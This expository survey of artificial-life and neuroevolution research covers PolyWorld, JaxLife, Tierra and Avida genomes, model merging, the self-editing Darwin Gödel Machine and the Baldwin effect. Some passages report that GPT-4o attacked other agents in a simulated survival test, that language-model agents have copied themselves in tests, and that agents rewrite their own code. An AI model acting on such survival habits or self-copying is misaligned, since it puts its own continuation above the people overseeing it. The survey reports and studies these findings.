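In *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld*, Yaeger (1994) hoped that artificial life could lead to artificial intelligence, because natural intelligence came from nervous systems that evolved in an ecology. PolyWorld's agents therefore have more elaborate bodies and brains than those in many later worlds.

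Each gene is an 8-bit number, which the simulator converts into a value between limits set by the experimenter. Eight genes cover the body and the course of life:

- size, strength and maximum speed
- a green colouring
- the mutation rate, and the number of points at which the parents' genes cross over
- lifespan
- the share of its energy that a parent gives to a child

Large agents can store more energy and do more damage in a fight, but moving costs them more.

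The other genes set how many groups of neurons the network has, how densely each pair of groups is connected, how orderly the wiring is, and how fast the connections learn. They do not list the connection weights. An early version stored a number for every connection, which took 40,000 genes for 200 neurons. The later version needs only 2,146 genes for a network of up to 185 neurons.

At birth, the simulator gives the connections random weights and feeds the network random noise for a while, so that it begins to organise itself before the agent enters the world. The weights keep changing throughout the agent's life. Yaeger used a Hebbian rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, which adjusts a connection according to the activity of the two neurons it joins:

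new weight = old weight + η × (a − 0.5) × (b − 0.5)

Here b is the activity of the sending neuron, between 0 and 1, a is the activity of the receiving neuron one step later, and η is the learning rate, which the genes set for each pair of groups. If both activities are above 0.5, or both are below it, the weight goes up. Otherwise it goes down. With η at 0.1 and activities of 0.9 and 0.8, the weight rises by 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.012. The rule contains no reward, so weights change whether or not the change is useful. Evolution has to produce wiring for which these adjustments help. Children inherit the genes but not the adjusted weights.

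To give each agent vision, the simulator draws the scene from its position at 22 by 22 pixels and passes one row of pixels to its network. One row is enough because the agents move on a flat plain. An agent looks redder as its fighting neuron becomes more active and bluer as its mating neuron does, so other agents could in principle see an attack coming.

Fighting, unlike mating, requires only one willing agent. The damage depends on the attacker's size, strength and energy, and on how active its fighting neuron is. An attack reduces the victim's health but not its value as food, so a killer can eat a carcass that still holds plenty of energy.

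Polyworld's agents do not always begin under natural selection. If deaths outnumber births at the start, the simulator adds new agents. Some are random, and others are offspring of the agents with the highest scores for eating, mating, moving, living a full lifespan and dying with energy to spare. The simulator stops adding agents once the population can sustain itself. Some populations sustain themselves immediately and others never do. Yaeger reports behaviour only from the successful runs, so his results do not show how often such behaviour evolves.

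Several populations evolved very simple ways to live. In a world without edges, the "frenetic joggers" ran straight ahead at full speed, always trying to eat and mate, and bumped into enough food and partners to survive. "Edge runners" circled the border, where they met mates and the remains of earlier runners. When Yaeger made the edges deadly, "dervishes" evolved, which avoided the edges by turning rapidly.

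None of these strategies needed vision, but some later agents used it. They sped up when they saw something, circled pieces of food while eating, and followed each other in small swarms. Agents also ran away or fought back when attacked. Yaeger programmed none of this behaviour, but the evidence for it is mostly what he saw on the screen. He had not analysed the swarming agents' neural networks, he had seen the circling and following in only one run, and he kept changing the code between runs.

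### A million steps without a reset

Three decades after the first versions of Polyworld, graphics processors made longer and larger runs practical. Hamon and colleagues simulated a million time steps in about 20 minutes. Their world is a grid of 200 by 400 cells, some containing food, and starts with 330 agents. The paper refers to thousands of agents, but its listed settings cap the population at 1,000.

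Each agent sees a square of 15 by 15 cells around it and can stay still or move in one of four directions. Its network is recurrent, so some of its output feeds back in at the next step and acts as a short-term memory. The network has only 2,445 weights, which is few even for a small network. An agent's weights stay fixed for life, and its offspring inherit them with some random noise added.

An agent starts with 3 units of energy, the maximum. It loses 0.025 per step and gains 1 from each piece of food, so it breaks even by eating once every 40 steps. If its energy stays above a threshold for 140 steps, it produces an offspring in its own cell and can then qualify again. It dies after 200 steps without energy or at age 650, which limits it to four offspring.

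This is a minimal criterion, so every agent that passes the threshold reproduces, and no one ranks the agents against each other. An agent that eats twice as much as it needs leaves no more offspring than one that eats just enough. In the arithmetic market, by contrast, Pilgrim and colleagues copied prompts only from the top earners, so earning more than a rival always helped.

Food is more likely to grow next to existing food. In the most fertile rows, an empty cell has a 0.00205 chance per step of growing food if there is food beside it, and a 0.00005 chance, 41 times lower, if there is none. Agents that eat all the food in an area therefore destroy most of its future supply.

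In the run that Hamon and colleagues analysed closely, food was plentiful at first, and most of the successful agents kept moving. Food dwindled as the population grew. After about 200,000 steps, a second type of agent became common, and the two types coexisted from then on. Travellers moved mostly in straight lines and ate what they came across, while stay-at-home foragers waited beside patches of food and let the food spread.

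To test whether individual agents adjusted to their surroundings, the researchers took 50 from the end of the run and put each alone in small test worlds with different amounts of food. They measured greediness as the share of 20-step periods with food in view in which the agent ate at least once. Nine of the 50 were significantly less greedy when food was plentiful than when it was scarce. Fifty tests at the usual 5% level would produce two or three false positives, so chance alone probably doesn't explain all nine, though it might explain a few. A well-fed agent also gives up little by holding back, because energy above 3 units is lost.

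In another test, the researchers let the agents reproduce, so competitors appeared. Average consumption rose, then slowed again as the agents spread out.

The paper's conclusion that agents selected by a minimal criterion learn to forage sustainably is too strong. Three of the five runs collapsed, even though the researchers had tuned the settings to find a stable world. In a fourth, travellers dominated and stripped the map of patches, and foragers appeared only for short periods. The two strategies coexisted lastingly in only one run. Hamon and colleagues contrast this coexistence with an earlier simulation by Nathanaël Aubert-Kato and colleagues, in which parents were chosen by fitness and a single strategy took over. But that simulation also had simpler agents, so the comparison can't show that the minimal criterion caused the different outcome.

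The experiment shows that restraint can evolve when no one rewards it directly. For restraint to evolve this way among AI agents, they would need to share a resource that recovers when they leave some of it alone, and to gain little from taking more than they need.

### JaxLife and its programmable robots

Lu, Beukman and colleagues (2024) built *JaxLife* to try to evolve culture and technology. They assumed that agents could skip the long period in which animals evolved bodies and basic control. Agents in its simulated world can instead make land more fertile, send messages and program robots.

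The networks are deeper than those of Hamon and colleagues. They use attention followed by a recurrent layer for memory. Attention, which language models also use, weighs many inputs against each other. An agent's weights do not change during its life. An agent with enough energy can choose to reproduce alone, and its offspring gets a randomly altered copy of its weights.

The robots neither eat nor reproduce, and they act several times for each step an agent takes. Each robot runs a short program that combines its memory with messages from its two nearest neighbours to produce its next action. A message from an agent changes that program.

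Lu and colleagues built some useful robots by hand, including ones that patrol a line, improve the soil or push agents across the map. They also proved that a row of robots can carry out any computation if the world is infinitely large. The proof shows what is possible in this world, but we can't infer from it what agents there will evolve to do.

The behaviour that evolved was much simpler. In a run of 65,536 steps with up to 128 agents and 32 robots, the agents formed diagonal stripes of fertile land and travelled along them. Energy use rose sharply, then fell when the stripes collapsed. Lu and colleagues call this rudimentary agriculture. As evidence of tool use, they report that the robots moved along the same stripes and that the robots' soil-improving action was strongest during the same period. This is consistent with agents using robots as farm tools, but the experiment had no matching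 run without robots to show how much the robots contributed.

To look for communication, the researchers calculated how much an agent's actions would change if the messages it received changed slightly. This sensitivity rose gradually in most settings, so messages had some influence on behaviour, but they may not have carried information or helped the agents. The researchers left testing this by switching the messages off for later work. With 256 agents, the largest number they tried, sensitivity stayed near zero, perhaps because messages from so many neighbours were mostly noise. Those larger populations also went through booms and crashes as they exhausted their main source of food.

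### What a body adds

Researchers often call these agents embodied, a term that does not require a physical robot. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) defines an embodied system as a physical, biological or simulated one that senses and acts on its environment, has a body with physical constraints, and keeps its identity over time. *Embodiment and Computational Creativity* (2021) also accepts virtual bodies, but reserves its most demanding category, "organismic" embodiment, for physical systems, because only physical forces really threaten to break a system apart. Neither Polyworld's agents nor language models meet that standard, so it does not rule out using the agents as a model of chatbots and coding agents.

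In simulated worlds, being embodied means having local senses, a position and a body that must be fed. Language-model agents already have something like local senses, because they can draw only on their training, their instructions and the results of their tools.

Spatial position is harder to match to anything in AI populations. In Hamon and colleagues' simulation, an offspring starts in its parent's cell and depends on whatever food the parent left there, whereas a new copy of a language model can start on any free machine and work for any customer. Results that depend on neighbours and local food, including the patient foragers, therefore transfer poorly to AI agents unless those agents are tied to particular resources.

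Agents can go bankrupt instead of starving, as they did in the arithmetic market, where they had no body or location. Each agent paid 1 unit of currency for every token (a short piece of text) it wrote and, where errors were fined, 500 units for every wrong answer. Budgets can also involve real money. In *OpenLife*, Masumori (2026) put language-model agents to work in the open world and reports the first outside income that they earned for themselves, though he doesn't claim to have created artificial life.

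In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) gave language models from 2024 and 2025 simulated bodies on a grid of 30 by 30 cells, without telling them to survive. Agents saw 5 by 5 cells, used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, and died when their energy reached zero. They could also share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy.

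When two agents had almost no energy and could find none, GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, but in only 17% when the prompt presented the situation as a game. These percentages look like five and one out of six trials, so the exact rates mean little. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked under either prompt and usually shared. In another test, GPT-4o always fetched a treasure when the path was safe, but did so in only a third of trials when the path crossed deadly poison.

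Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on human text gives models habits that favour survival. They may be right, but these habits did not evolve on the grid. When an agent starved, one running copy ended and the model's weights did not change. An agent's body was a few lines of text in a prompt, and agents collected two to three times as much energy when the prompt listed coordinates as when it showed a map made of text characters.

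That last point matters more to the analogy than the body does. In Polyworld, an agent that starves before mating passes on no genes. In the arithmetic market, a bankrupt agent's prompt left the population. On Masumori and Ikegami's grid, an agent's death did not change what later agents inherited, so hunger could reveal the models' existing habits but not select for new ones.

Embodiment may still matter for what agents can do. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) argues that agents that never face the conditions of physical life may be poorly equipped to maintain themselves in open-ended environments. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) replies in effect that an agent needs contact with an environment but can get it without a body. Selection needs a resource that can run out and something heritable that disappears when it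 does, whether or not either paper is right.

### How far the results depend on the built world

Polyworld's "indolent cannibals" show how much a single rule can matter. They hardly moved, and they mated with, fought, killed and ate their relatives. They were most common in early versions, in which parents did not have to give their children any energy. Each birth created energy from nothing, and the cannibals lived on it. When Yaeger made parents give their children some of their own energy, the behaviour appeared only occasionally, near the corners of the world.

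Yaeger removed the carcasses to test whether the cannibals stayed together for food, as their name implies. Similar colonies still evolved, and their main advantage was that a mate was always close by.

Other worlds are just as sensitive. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) describes simulations with populations of more than 60,000 agents. Giving the agents a compass cut the rate of extinction by about 97%. Agents without one wandered inland from the water and could not find their way back. Lu and colleagues say that results in JaxLife can "vary wildly" with the initial conditions.

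Some settings exist only to keep the simulation going. In *Neuroevolution Arena*, Ge and Cheng (2026) make the energy cost of living depend on the total population, p. Above 800 agents, they multiply the basic cost by

1 + ((p − 800) / 130)²

An agent's upkeep is about 86 times as high in a population of 2,000 as in one of 800. Ge and Cheng used trial runs to choose the constants in the upkeep formula (800 and 130), aiming to keep small populations alive and discourage crowding. They also penalise agents that have too few or too many similar neighbours, and give rare types a bonus. Which agents are fittest in this world therefore depends partly on Ge and Cheng's choice of numbers.

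Ge and Cheng tested how stable such claims are. They trained agents under six conditions, three times each, then froze the networks and let them compete. When all six kinds competed at once, the winner depended on the training run and the ecological setting. Two researchers who each trained every kind once and held one contest would both have found a clear winner, but not necessarily the same one.

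The designer's choices also shape results in digital organisms, as Tierra's slicer and Avida's reward table show. Neural worlds depend on more of these choices, because someone has to specify the senses, the food, the energy used by movement and the rule for reproduction before anything can evolve. A finding is more likely to carry over to AI if it holds when those settings change, or if the setting it depends on has a known counterpart. The cannibals' free energy has a counterpart wherever a company pays for every new copy that an agent starts and charges the agent nothing.

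## What is copied and mutated: machine code, network weights and prompts

Evolution can only work with the changes that a genome allows. A list of instructions, a set of network weights and a page of text respond very differently to mutation. Three questions help to compare them:

1. How much does a small change to the genome alter behaviour?
2. Does the genome contain the machinery that copies it?
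3. Can other members of the population read it or run it?

### Why machine code breaks

Ray calls ordinary machine languages brittle. The share of possible programs that work in such a language is "virtually zero", so almost any mutation ruins a working program.

Part of the problem is the number of possible instructions. Core War's language has ten basic instructions, but most of them carry one or two numbers, such as an address to jump to, which mutations can also change. Counting every combination, Ray arrived at about 100 billion different instructions. Tierra's language has only 32, because none of its instructions carries a number. A program that needs a number builds it by flipping the lowest bit of a value in its processor and shifting the bits to the left. Each instruction is specified by five bits, and all 32 patterns are valid, so a mutation always produces an instruction the processor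 can execute.

Template addressing helps jumps reach the right code after a mutation shifts it. Suppose a program jumps to address 500, and a mutation inserts an instruction before that address. Everything after the insertion moves by one, so the jump lands in the wrong place. A Tierra program instead jumps to the nearest matching pattern, which moves with the code it marks.

Mutations can still be harmful in programs that use templates. Templates make up 48 of the ancestor's 80 instructions, and so 240 of its 400 bits. One in five flips in these bits changes a 0 symbol to a 1 or the reverse, which produces a different template. The other four in five change the symbol to another instruction, which shortens or destroys the template.

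Most possible programs do nothing useful, even in a language designed for evolution. In Avida, for example, very few eight-instruction programs can replicate. But mutation starts from a program that works, so its chance of producing another working program depends on how many of the programs one mutation away also work.

### One flipped bit or a little noise everywhere

Flipping just one of the ancestor's 400 bits can have a large effect or none. The flip that produced the 45-instruction parasite removed almost half of the offspring's code.

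Most recent neural worlds mutate genomes in the opposite way, by changing every weight slightly. Bejjani and colleagues add a random number to each weight at birth, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.03. To measure the total change, we can treat the weights as the coordinates of a point, with one dimension per weight, and take the straight-line distance between parent and child. For n weights and a standard deviation of σ, the expected distance is very nearly

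σ × √n

With 20,000 weights, this is 0.03 × 141, or about 4.2. The main networks in these experiments have 22,465 weights, which gives 4.5.

Each weight still changes only a little. The standard method used to set the first generation's weights gives a connection into a unit with 64 inputs a typical size of about 0.18, six times the noise. Each unit also adds up many inputs, so the random changes partly cancel out. A child therefore tends to behave much like its parent, even though all its weights are slightly different.

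Mutations to network weights can be too small or too large for a population to survive. Bejjani and colleagues varied the mutation noise in a world where agents could evolve long trips inland to collect resources, with four runs at each setting. The trips evolved in at least three of the four runs at noise levels between 0.006 and about 0.079. Populations died out at 0.003, where mutation was too weak to produce the new behaviour, and at 0.3, where children differed too much from their parents. Storing the weights at low precision may have raised the lower limit, since the researchers found that it required larger mutations.

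Tierra's programs shrank fastest when copying caused about one mutation every four generations, while the neural agents evolved with more than 22,000 small changes at every birth.

### Who does the copying

In most evolutionary simulations, the genome is data that the simulator copies. Ray argued that such a simulator must also determine selection, so organisms could never invent their own ways to succeed.

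In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (2024), a neural agent with at least 85 units of energy can choose to spend 30 of them on reproduction if the population is below its maximum. The simulator makes the copy, but whether an agent reaches 85 units depends on its behavior and on which other agents are eating the plants. The copying itself works the same way for every agent, never breaks and cannot evolve.

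In a neural world, the simulator copies the agents, so they have no copy routine. Parasites like Tierra's, which lost their own copy routine and ran a neighbour's, therefore cannot evolve. A mutation can stop an agent from triggering reproduction, but no change to its weights affects how the simulator makes copies.

Neural agents can still exploit each other by taking food or killing. In Ge and Cheng's world, the winners of a fight share the victim's energy, and one of their offspring may take its place. This is closer to predation than to what happens in Tierra, because the winners take energy and space while the simulator still does the copying.

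### Networks that copy themselves, or seem to

A network cannot directly output all its own weights. Schmidgall (2021) explains in *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* that every extra output needs at least one extra weight, so the weights always outnumber the outputs. Neural network quines, named after programs that print their own code, get around this with an indirect encoding, but they still need outside software to train and copy them.

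Schmidgall instead trained a network to write out its training program's source code one character at a time. Once the network gets the code right, the program runs that code as a new program, which trains its own network from random weights.

To add evolution, Schmidgall let each program produce two offspring, with random changes to the learning rate and to three settings for network size. At most 16 programs could run at once, and a supervising program stopped the oldest when another started. Over 500 programs, the average time to produce a copy fell from 175 seconds to 41. Much of this gain probably came from the learning rate, which rose from 0.001 to about 0.015.

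As in Tierra, the genome included the copying routine, but here the genome was the source code, not the network's weights. Mutation could change only four numbers in that code. It could make the copying routine slower or faster but could not delete or replace it, so this experiment could not have produced parasites like Tierra's.

In *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata*, Jain, Reimers and Nichele (2026) gave every square of a grid its own neural network with 44 parameters. Each network reads the states of its own square and the eight around it, then sets its square's next state. A square dies if the part of the output that marks it as alive falls below a threshold. Occasionally, a square receives a copy of a living neighbour's network. In the long runs, each of the 40 weights that could mutate had a 2% chance of changing by up to 1 in either direction, so about 45% of copies were exact.

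In the long runs, the researchers tested 24 combinations of settings, running each five times for 1,000 generations. Life persisted in all five runs with 20 of the combinations. The other four combined very short lives with frequent replacement of working networks by mutated copies. The grid's update rule copies the networks, so they are not self-replicating, despite the title. A network contributes only by keeping its square alive, so the system belongs with the other neural worlds.

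Jain and colleagues argue that neural rules suit evolution because they can change gradually, whereas any mutation to a discrete rule table could be catastrophic. But their shorter runs suggest a drawback, because at high mutation rates a single type of state came to dominate the grid even as the genomes became more varied. They suspect, but have not yet tested, that repeated mutations made the weights so large that the units got stuck at the extremes of their output range, where further changes had little effect.

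### Matching the genomes to AI systems

| Genome | Effect of a small change | What makes the copy | Who else can read or run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra program | Anything from nothing to loss of the copy routine | The program's own code, or a neighbour's | Any program |
| Avida program | Anything from nothing to loss of the copy routine | The program's own code | No other organism |
| Neural agent's weights | Usually a slight shift in behaviour | The simulator | No other agent |
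| Language model's weights | Usually slight if random, but training chooses the direction | Ordinary file-copying software | Anyone, if the developer publishes them |
| Prompt or scaffold | Hard to predict, since one line can matter a great deal | Outside software or the agent itself | Anyone with access to the files |

The weights of fine-tuned models are the closest match to neural genomes, but they vary because of training, not mutations during copying. Software copies a model's files exactly, and training then adjusts each weight in the direction calculated to reduce the model's errors on chosen examples. Base models usually inherit a recipe instead of weights, which makes them more like Polyworld's agents.

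Blind mutation can also improve language models. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added Gaussian noise to every weight of models that had finished their main training. They defined solution density as the probability that a random change improves a model's score on a task by at least some margin m:

density(m) = P[score(θ + ε) ≥ score(θ) + m]

Here θ is the original weights and ε is the noise, which has a standard deviation of 0.005. In one family of models, with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, the density rose with model size. Most of the altered models were specialists, better than the original at one task and worse at others.

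How far this extends depends on the behaviour. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a similar search that found models better at school mathematics problems in 12 of 18 cases. The search found no improvement in any model for the three behaviours that depended on the narrowest range of weights.

Gan and Isola select up to 50 of the best altered models and combine their answers by vote. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, obtained similar gains without changing the weights. They gave each copy of a model a fixed random preference for some tokens over others, selected the best copies, and combined their answers by vote. On a mathematics test, this raised one model's accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%, while adding noise to all the weights raised it to 74.7%.

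Much of the gain therefore came from selection and voting, and a vote among 50 models gives little evidence about whether any one mutant is much fitter than its parent. A set of token preferences is also a kind of genome, since it stays the same from task to task and can be copied. It has one number for each token in the vocabulary instead of billions of weights, so useful variation in an AI population may lie outside the weights.

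### Model merging as recombination

Developers can also combine the weights of existing models, which is called model merging. The simplest method takes an average, position by position:

child's weight = a × (weight in parent A) + (1 − a) × (weight in parent B)

With a at 0.5, both parents count equally. This resembles recombination in biology, where offspring get a mixture of their parents' genes.

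Combining two networks' weights works best when the same position has a similar role in both. Models fine-tuned from the same base model usually meet this condition because they started with identical weights. Two networks trained separately can do the same job with their units in a different order, and averaging their weights would then mix unrelated connections. Lu and colleagues made JaxLife's agents reproduce alone for a related reason, since combining two networks of fixed shape is difficult. In some of Ge and Cheng's agents, each weight comes from one parent or the other, while in others the child receives the average of its parents' weights.

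Recombination happens by accident in Tierra. Some parasites make copying errors that move pieces of code from one program to another, possibly because they don't distinguish the code of living programs from that of dead ones. Ray found that these rearrangements could keep evolution going even without bit flips, though he had not worked out the mechanism.

Unlike swapping whole genes, repeated averaging removes the differences that selection acts on. If two parents' weights vary independently, their average has half the variance. Dufour and colleagues tested a "model soup", which averages the weights of several altered models. On a number puzzle called Countdown, the original model scored 66.6% and the soup 68.4%, while a vote among separate altered models from a larger search reached 91.7%. On the mathematics test, the soup did slightly worse than the original.

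We should expect this when the parents differ only by random noise. The average of 50 independent random changes is only about a seventh as large as a single one, so the soup ends up close to the original model. Fine-tuned models differ in directions determined by training, and merging them could preserve more of what each parent learned.

### Prompts, scaffolds and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Prompts and scaffolds are more like Tierra's genomes, because other agents can read, copy and use them. Müller and colleagues point out that language-model agents have copied themselves in tests, so the copying need not depend on outside software.

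The mutations are very different, though. Random changes to a program's text would usually break it. A language model that rewords a prompt, as in the arithmetic market, or edits a scaffold makes changes toward a goal, and it can change many lines at once so that they still work together.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which coding agents edit their own scaffolds. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead. The language model stays fixed, and the genome is the Python code around it.

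The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each round then works as follows:

1. The system chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes the change to its own code, which produces an offspring.
4. The system tests the offspring on ten coding tasks, then on more if it does well enough.
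5. If the offspring can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where s is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of working offspring it already has. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no offspring gets a value of 0.5. One that solves a fifth of them gets 0.047, so the first agent is about ten times as likely to be chosen. After nine working offspring, its value drops to 0.05 and the two are almost level. Weak agents therefore keep a chance to reproduce, and nothing in the archive dies.

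After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate experiment on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full test. The agents had evolved better tools for viewing and editing files, and had begun to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000.

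The archive made a large difference. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the latest working agent, the SWE-bench score reached just 23.0%. When they always chose the highest scorer as the parent, it reached 39.7%. The best agent in the full run descended from two agents that had scored lower than their parents.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a version in which the original agent made every edit, so offspring no longer used their own editing tools to produce the next generation. The SWE-bench score rose to 39.0%, and 32.5% of offspring could still edit code. In the full system, where each parent edited itself, the score reached 50.0% and 51.3% of offspring could still edit code. This suggests that inherited editing machinery can improve as it evolves, although the SWE-bench results come from single runs and the full system cost about twice as much.

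The same figures show that scaffolds still break easily. Nearly half of the offspring lost the ability to edit code, even though a language model was making deliberate changes. Unlike Tierra's parasites, these agents could not use another's code to replace what they had lost, so their line of descent ended.

A scaffold can also be moved to a different language model more easily than changes to weights can. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the model used during the run, the original scaffold scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved one scored 59.5%. The benefit was much smaller on Polyglot, where the original scored 35.6% and the evolved one 36.8%. A scaffold's performance depends partly on the model and the task, just as fitness depends on the environment.

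A high test score doesn't guarantee good descendants either. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that judges an agent by its own performance and that of all its descendants.

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on a fixed, human-written procedure to decide what each parent should improve. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that procedure part of the code that agents can edit. Agents that had evolved on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots also became better at producing agents for an unfamiliar task, grading mathematics solutions. Agents from the older system showed little or no such improvement. In the main experiments, however, people still set the rules for choosing parents and the tests used for scoring, and agents could not edit either.

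## Learning during life and what offspring inherit

A genome determines how an agent starts out, but some agents change during their lives. There are four cases:

| Case | What happens during life | What offspring start with | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed behaviour | The same rules apply until death | The parent's rules | Tierra's programs, many Avida organisms |
| Built-in responses | Behaviour switches with conditions, following a rule in the genome | The same rule | Some Avida organisms |
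| Learning that dies with the learner | Experience changes later behaviour | The genome, without what the parent learned | Polyworld's agents, a few Avida organisms |
| Inherited learning | Experience changes later behaviour | What the parent learned | Fine-tuned language models |

A built-in response depends only on current conditions, whereas an agent that has learned from its past may react differently to conditions it has met before. Hamon and colleagues' agents have a short-term memory that lets them learn a little in this sense without changing their weights.

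### Digital organisms that respond and learn

Biologists call a built-in response to conditions phenotypic plasticity. Fortuna (2022), in *The phenotypic plasticity of an evolving digital organism*, measured how common it is in Avida by testing 512,000 genomes of 100 instructions each in 1,000 environments that differed only in the numbers organisms read as input. About 45% of the genomes performed different logic functions in different environments. In 29% of all genomes, the organism ran the same instructions every time, but its output matched a different function when the input numbers changed. In the other 16%, the numbers also changed which instructions ran, which is possible because some Avida instructions compare two stored numbers and skip the next step depending on the result.

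Plastic organisms that changed the sequence of instructions they ran executed about 1,967 instructions to produce an offspring, compared with 986 for plastic organisms that always ran the same sequence.

Fortuna sampled these genomes at random rather than evolving them, so the 45% describes possible programs, not the ones selection favours. *Adaptive Phenotypic Plasticity Stabilizes Evolution in Fluctuating Environments* (2021) reports on populations that did evolve. When their environment kept changing, Avida populations without plasticity went through more frequent selective sweeps, in which one type replaces the rest, and lost useful traits as a result. Plastic populations retained new traits more easily.

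Pontes, Mobley and colleagues (2020) evolved digital organisms in Avida that learned to associate signals along a trail with turns. According to Michigan State University's *Evolution of learning is key to better artificial intelligence*, an organism that took a wrong turn corrected itself, remembered what the signal meant, and finished the trail without another mistake. Some could relearn the signals when the researchers switched them partway along. Simple reflexes evolved first and provided the building blocks for learning. An internal value system that reinforced successful behaviour evolved alongside learning. Ferguson and Ofria (2023) call associative learning in such systems a "rare yet evolvable trait".

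### The Baldwin effect

Learning can affect evolution even when offspring do not inherit what their parents learned. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed this in 1896, and Hinton and Nowlan demonstrated it with a very simple simulation in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987).

Their imaginary organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections. Only one of the 2^20 (about a million) arrangements is of any use. Each connection has its own gene, which can make the connection present (1), make it absent (0), or leave it to a switch that the organism sets during its life (?). The organism tries random switch settings and stops if it finds the right network.

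Without switches, an organism with 19 correct genes is no fitter than one with none, so selection cannot favour near misses. Now suppose that k of the genes are switches and all the others are correct. The organism's chance of finding the network in n tries is

1 − (1 − 2^−k)^n

With 1,000 tries, the chance of finding the correct settings is about 3% for 15 switches, 62% for 10, and almost 100% for 5. Organisms with more correct genes are more likely to succeed, so selection can increase the number of correct genes step by step. Offspring inherit the genes but not the switch settings their parents found. Houghton writes in a commentary on the paper that learning makes a partial set of the required genes valuable when it would otherwise be useless.

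In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, populations with learning found the right network after producing far fewer than a million organisms. Populations without learning never found it, and even if one organism had, mating would probably have broken up the arrangement. Evolution tended to leave the last few connections as switches because learning could set them quickly.

Hinton and Nowlan chose this problem because it is extremely hard for evolution alone. They acknowledge that the Baldwin effect is of little interest where small genetic improvements already lead to a solution. Their organism must also recognise the right network when it finds it, and the simulation assumes that it can.

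### Evolving the ability to judge

In an experiment published in 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman let agents evolve their own way of judging success. Each agent lived on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, and trees to hide in. Its two neural networks were an action network, which chose its moves, and an evaluation network, which scored each situation. If the score rose after a move, the agent became more likely to repeat that move in similar situations, and less likely if the score fell.

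Learning changed only the action network. The evaluation network stayed fixed for life, so evolution determined what the agent treated as good, and the agent learned how to get it. An agent whose evaluation network scored carnivores highly would learn to approach them and probably leave few offspring.

Ackley and Littman reported that populations with both evolution and learning outlived the others, but they gave few of their settings and no statistical tests. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the experiment, choosing the missing settings themselves. They ran 4,000 trials of each type, for up to 2,000 steps each, and measured how long it took for all the agents to die. They also replaced the networks with short programs of two rules, whose influence on the agent's moves depends on what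 the agent senses.

| Population | Average survival with neural networks (steps) | With rules (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |
| Neither, with fixed weights | 905 | Not tested |

Agents that moved at random lasted 864 steps on average, longer than neural agents that evolved but could not learn. Adding learning to evolution extended the neural populations' survival by 239 steps, while adding evolution to learning extended it by only 61. The time limit may partly explain this difference, because selection needs several generations to have an effect and learning begins immediately.

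The results also depended on the type of controller. Rule-based agents that only learned outlasted neural agents that both learned and evolved, and rule-based agents that only evolved did better than random movement. The poor results from evolution alone therefore apply to these neural networks in short runs and do not show how evolution and learning compare in general.

### Training inside each generation

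In *Evolving Self-Supervised Neural Networks* (Le, 2019), each agent inherits an action network and a teacher network of the same shape. After every step, the action network's weights shift so that its output moves closer to the teacher network's. The teacher network never changes during life. Agents that eat more food are more likely to become parents, and their offspring inherit both networks as they were at the parents' births, without the learned changes.

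Le ran 20 agents for 100 generations of 5,000 steps each, on four maps with food and poison. On the easiest map, where moving straight ahead leads to food, agents that evolved and taught themselves gained about 40 more units of energy on average than agents that only evolved. On the two hardest maps, agents that only evolved ate nothing. Agents that only taught themselves averaged close to zero energy on every map, because the population as a whole never learned to tell food from poison.

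The total failure on the hard maps probably occurred because an agent with nothing in view receives seven zeros as input, and a network with fixed weights and no memory responds to them with the same action every time. The agent runs in a straight line, circles or stands still, and none of these leads to food from the starting positions on those maps. A self-teaching agent's weights keep shifting, so it can change direction even when it sees nothing. Some random movement might also have helped, but Le did not test this.

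*Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* uses a much stronger form of learning. Its agents train by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network's weights to make rewarded actions more likely. In every generation, each agent trains for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. The researchers then score the trained agents on 100 new episodes to choose the parents. Offspring inherit the network's layout, its weights from before training, and the learning algorithm's settings. They do not inherit the trained weights, so each new agent must train again. With 150 agents and 400 generations, this adds up to about six billion steps of training.

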